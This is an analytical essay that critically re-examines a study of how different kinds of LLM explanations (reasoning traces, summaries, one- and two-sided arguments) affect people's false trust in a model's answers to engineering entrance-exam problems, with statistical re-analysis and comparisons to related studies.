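A reader unsure about Joe Torre could have looked him up, but people also ask language models questions whose answers they can't check. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati studied this situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). They used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering institutes, and recruited high-school graduates through Prolific, a website for paid studies. The participants had studied these subjects and could follow an explanation, but most couldn't have solved the problems.

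### Five ways to present an answer

The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a language model that generates a long stretch of working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. Everyone saw the problem and R1's answer, and four of the groups also saw some text:

- The answer-only group saw nothing more.
- The trace group saw R1's full reasoning trace.
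- The summary group saw a summary of the trace, written by a different model, GPT-4o-mini.
- The one-sided group saw an argument that the answer was correct.
- The two-sided group saw reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect.

Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Four of the eight problems were the same for everybody. Before seeing an answer, people said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem.

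Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote both the one-sided and the two-sided explanations. Its instructions contained only the problem and R1's answer, so it would argue for a wrong answer as readily as for a right one. For the same reason, its explanations can't be a record of how R1 reached the answer. Having R1 explain its own answers wouldn't have provided such a record either. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model generates an explanation of its own answer by the same process as the answer, without access to information about that process.

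The two-sided explanations could also be twice as long, because V3 could write up to 250 words for each side, and the instructions for the supporting half were worded differently. The two kinds of explanation therefore differed in more than the added objections. But everyone saw R1's answer, which makes this a cleaner test than the fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, where readers of two-sided explanations never saw the model's verdict.

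### Reasons against a correct answer

One of the problems asks for an integral, which is the area under a curve. The function is x² cos x ÷ (1 + eˣ), between −π/2 and π/2, and there are four options:

| Option | Value | As a decimal |
|---|---|---|
| A | π²/4 − 2 | 0.47 |
| B | π²/4 + 2 | 4.47 |
| C | π² − e^(π/2) | 5.06 |
| D | π² + e^(π/2) | 14.68 |

R1 correctly chose A. V3's supporting argument uses the symmetry of x² cos x to remove the denominator, then works out the simpler integral in steps to get A.

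The opposing argument lists possible mistakes. Someone could misapply the symmetry rule, get −1 instead of 1 in one of the steps and end up with B, or forget to halve a quantity and get a value that isn't among the options. A student could make any of these mistakes, but R1 had made none of them, and the text gives no reason to think it had. Similar warnings would fit almost any calculation. They would show a reader who couldn't do the integral where to look for a mistake, but not whether there was one.

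A better explanation could have given these readers something to check. The function never rises above 0.55, and the interval is about 3.14 wide, so the area must be less than 1.8, and only answer A is that small. Someone who has forgotten how to integrate could still follow this argument, and it would have exposed the error if R1 had chosen B.

V3 had to generate objections to both right and wrong answers. As with the fact-checking arguments, they could help only if the objections to wrong answers were noticeably better than those to right answers.

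### What false trust measures

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of the accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

False trust is the percentage of accepted answers that are wrong. If someone accepts five answers and two are wrong, her false trust is 40%. This measure is useful to anyone who has to act on accepted answers, but it doesn't count the correct answers that people reject. Someone who accepts one correct answer and rejects three others that are also correct has a false trust of zero. The score is undefined for someone who rejects every answer, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

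| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

(Some accuracies don't quite match the acceptance rates, apparently because one calculation left out a person from some groups. The paper's appendix gives 53.1% for the answer alone, 57.5% for summaries and 58.0% for one-sided explanations.)

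People who saw two-sided explanations accepted the fewest wrong answers and had the lowest false trust. They still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers, and random guessing would have been 50% accurate.

### Did only the two-sided explanations help?

Palod and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that the two-sided explanation was "the only condition that genuinely improves" people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They argue that only this group accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer-only group, but the summary group did too, accepting 66.0% of right answers and 51.0% of wrong ones. So did the trace group, although its improvement on wrong answers was a negligible 0.2 points. False trust was also lower with every kind of explanation than with none.

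Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, but the abstract also states that they made people accept more answers whether or not they were correct. That description fits the one-sided explanations better, since they raised both rates, though by 13.6 points for right answers and only 3.8 for wrong ones.

Signal detection theory offers a fairer test. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, recommend this way of looking at how people detect a system's inaccurate outputs. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper about when language models act, gives the standard formulas. Applied to the acceptance of answers, they are:

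sensitivity = z(right answers accepted) − z(wrong answers accepted)

criterion = −½ × [z(right answers accepted) + z(wrong answers accepted)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. For two-sided explanations, 67.7% becomes 0.46 and 46.9% becomes −0.08, so sensitivity, the difference between them, is 0.54. A negative criterion means people lean towards accepting.

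| What people saw | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 0.54 | −0.19 |

On these estimates, the traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones at least as well as the two-sided explanations did. But people who read a trace or a one-sided argument became more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong, while people who read both sides were no more willing than those who saw the answer alone. That is an advantage of two-sided explanations if accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm, but it is a different benefit from helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

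The traces may have done well because they aren't entirely one-sided, though the study didn't test this. R1's trace for the integral includes a doubt about whether its symmetry rule is always valid, followed by a derivation to check the rule. A trace that ends in a wrong answer might contain more doubts, or unresolved ones, which a reader might notice without following the mathematics.

### How much chance could explain

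Two-sided explanations beat one-sided ones by roughly two percentage points. With about 200 judgements in each group, the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of about five points, so chance could easily have produced this gap. Detecting a difference that small reliably would have taken over 6,000 judgements, or about 800 people, per group. Even this assumes that every judgement is independent, but each person made eight.

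The appendix reports a regression that allows for differences between people and between problems. Compared with people who read two-sided explanations, those who saw only the answer had 28% lower odds of judging correctly (p = 0.032), and those who read one-sided explanations had 73% higher odds of accepting a wrong answer (p = 0.017). The trace group's accuracy did not differ significantly from the two-sided group's (p = 0.933).

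The evidence for both significant results is weaker than it looks. The appendix gives the plain difference in accuracy between two-sided explanations and the answer alone as 7.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0, so the true difference could be zero. The interval for the effect of one-sided explanations on wrong answers also includes zero. A simple test that treats all the judgements as independent gives a p-value of about 0.15 for the accuracy difference, and allowing for repeated judgements by the same person would normally make the result less certain. The paper doesn't explain why its regression gave a much more precise estimate. The regression also included 12 comparisons of people's judgements, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

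Explanations of some kind probably helped these people a little. There is tentative evidence that two-sided explanations helped more than one-sided ones when the model's answer was wrong, but almost none that they led to better accuracy overall.

### People who knew the solution and people who didn't

The researchers also divided the judgements by how familiar people said they were with each problem. The table shows accuracy.

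| What people saw | Knew the solution at once | Thought they might find it with time | Couldn't solve the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who knew the solution did best with no explanation and seem to have done worst with two-sided explanations, perhaps because V3's objections made them doubt a sound judgement. But the published percentages fit only 13 such judgements with two-sided explanations, so one or two different decisions would have changed this result.

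In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), Zhu, Truong and colleagues found something similar with 19 undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and reading. They judged a model's answers to competition problems correctly 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% of the time when they also saw the model's working. Evidently, they could check many of the answers themselves. Access to evidence may have a similar effect, since Sun reports that explanations did not increase overreliance when fact-checkers had documents to consult.

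Two-sided explanations did best among people who thought they might solve the problem given time. These people may have known enough to judge whether an objection applied, which readers must do to use V3's list of possible slips. The study was designed around people who couldn't solve the problem at all, and two-sided explanations had no clear advantage among them. In this group, the traces produced slightly higher accuracy than the two-sided explanations and slightly lower false trust (43.9% against 45.9%).

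### The most helpful explanation

After each judgement, people in the four groups with explanations said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer.

| What people saw | Rated helpful | Accuracy when rated helpful | Accuracy when rated unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 56.5% | 55.8% | 66.7% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.0% | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 83.0% | 59.6% | 50.0% |
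| Two-sided explanation | 72.4% | 64.0% | 50.9% |

The ratings are nearly the reverse of what the question asked for. R1 produced only one of the four texts, the trace, while working towards the answer, and people found it the least helpful. They gave the highest ratings to one-sided arguments that another model wrote afterwards. People seem to have rated the texts on clarity, understandably, since they had no way to know how R1 worked.

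People also tended to believe an answer when they rated its trace helpful. They accepted 86.7% of these answers and 35.6% of the others, but they judged the others more accurately. A trace that made no sense to them may have been a useful warning. With two-sided explanations, by contrast, people judged more accurately when they found the text helpful. This is encouraging, but they rated the text after making their decision, so we can't tell whether the helpful texts caused the better judgements.

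Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, found another mismatch between the format people preferred and how well they performed with it. Their 50 participants looked for errors the researchers had planted in a model's working, which was shown in six formats. The most popular format, preferred by 26%, sets out a plan and then carries it out. Participants identified the faulty step 57.1% of the time with this format, compared with 95.5% for plain step-by-step working. They also reported errors in 19.2% of the correct working in the plan format, compared with 7.7% in the plain format. Each person saw one problem in all six formats, so a correct version could reveal the error in a faulty one. Each percentage also comes from a few dozen judgements at most.

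Palod and colleagues suspect that one-sided arguments persuade because developers train models to produce text that people find satisfying. They didn't test this, but Zhu and colleagues have some evidence for it. Zhu's team followed two small models through their training and measured how well readers could judge the models' answers from their working. The readers were other language models standing in for people. Training on people's preferences made wrong answers harder to catch. On school arithmetic problems, for example, readers of one model's working caught 71.7% of the hardest-to-spot errors before this stage and 60.2% after it. The result still needs confirming with human readers.

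### If half the answers weren't wrong

Palod and colleagues deliberately chose a 50% error rate, because if nearly every answer is right, people who accept everything do well and the explanations hardly matter. This choice makes differences between the explanations easier to see, but it also determines which explanation performs best.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and people accept its correct and incorrect answers at the rates found in the study.

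| | One-sided explanation | Two-sided explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 900 | 666 | 609 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 100 | 58 | 47 |
| False trust | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| Correct judgements, out of 1,000 | 708 | 662 |

Two-sided explanations still produce less false trust than one-sided ones, but they now lead to 46 more mistakes. They would be worth using only if accepting a wrong answer did more than five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. At these rates, they produce more correct judgements than one-sided explanations only when the model is wrong more than about 36% of the time. A person who accepted all 1,000 answers without reading anything would be right 900 times.

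Zhu and colleagues propose a score that does not reward accepting every answer. They sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a reader could judge it correctly without the explanation. They then average the share of correct judgements across the four groups. Someone who accepts everything gets 100% in two groups and 0% in the other two, for a score of 50%, however accurate the model is. The score also shows whether an explanation helps people avoid mistakes they would otherwise make or leads them to abandon correct judgements.

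People would probably behave differently if errors were rarer. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When a tenth of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, and they missed a smaller share as cancerous cells became more common. If the same is true of a model's wrong answers, users of an accurate model would catch a smaller share of its errors than Palod and colleagues' participants did, whatever explanation they read.

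### Judging an answer and checking a label

Judging R1's answer to a multiple-choice problem is like checking a classifier's label in that the system has picked one of a fixed set of options. V3's two-sided text gives reasons for and against that option, and its second half also includes part of a why-not explanation where it describes the mistake that would lead to B. Other problems in the set ask for a number and have no alternative options to compare.

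The participants, however, were in a very different position from a woman sorting her own email, who knows where a message belongs. An explanation can only help her find out why the classifier put it elsewhere. Most of these participants, like the English speakers who judged Kannada digits, didn't know the right answer. They also only had to accept or reject answers, not supply the correct one or find the faulty step, and they couldn't change R1. The study therefore covers detecting errors, but not diagnosing or correcting them.

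The reasons also differ in whether they describe what the model computed. In the email sorter, "server" counted against Resumes because of a number the classifier used. V3's objection that someone might have misapplied a symmetry rule had no connection with anything R1 computed, so understanding it would teach a person about integrals but not about R1.

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, studied a task closer to labelling. They had 450 people report illegal social media posts and choose the provision of German criminal law that each one broke. One group had no help. For a second group, the program highlighted one provision and gave a short reason for it. A third group could read arguments for and against several provisions. Each person with help reported two posts, one with correct assistance and one with an error planted by the researchers,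 such as suggesting the law on incitement for a post that broke the law on hate speech.

When the assistance was wrong, people who read arguments on both sides chose the correct provision more often than people given a single suggestion. Their mistakes were also legally closer to the right answer, especially when the planted error was a similar provision or one that was too broad. When the single suggestion was correct, the people given it decided faster.

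These participants had to choose a label themselves, which is a stronger test than accepting or rejecting an answer. But the program highlighted a provision only for the group with one-sided reasons. The other group had no suggested label to rely on, so some of its advantage may have come from not seeing a highlight. A designer could remove the highlight without writing any arguments.
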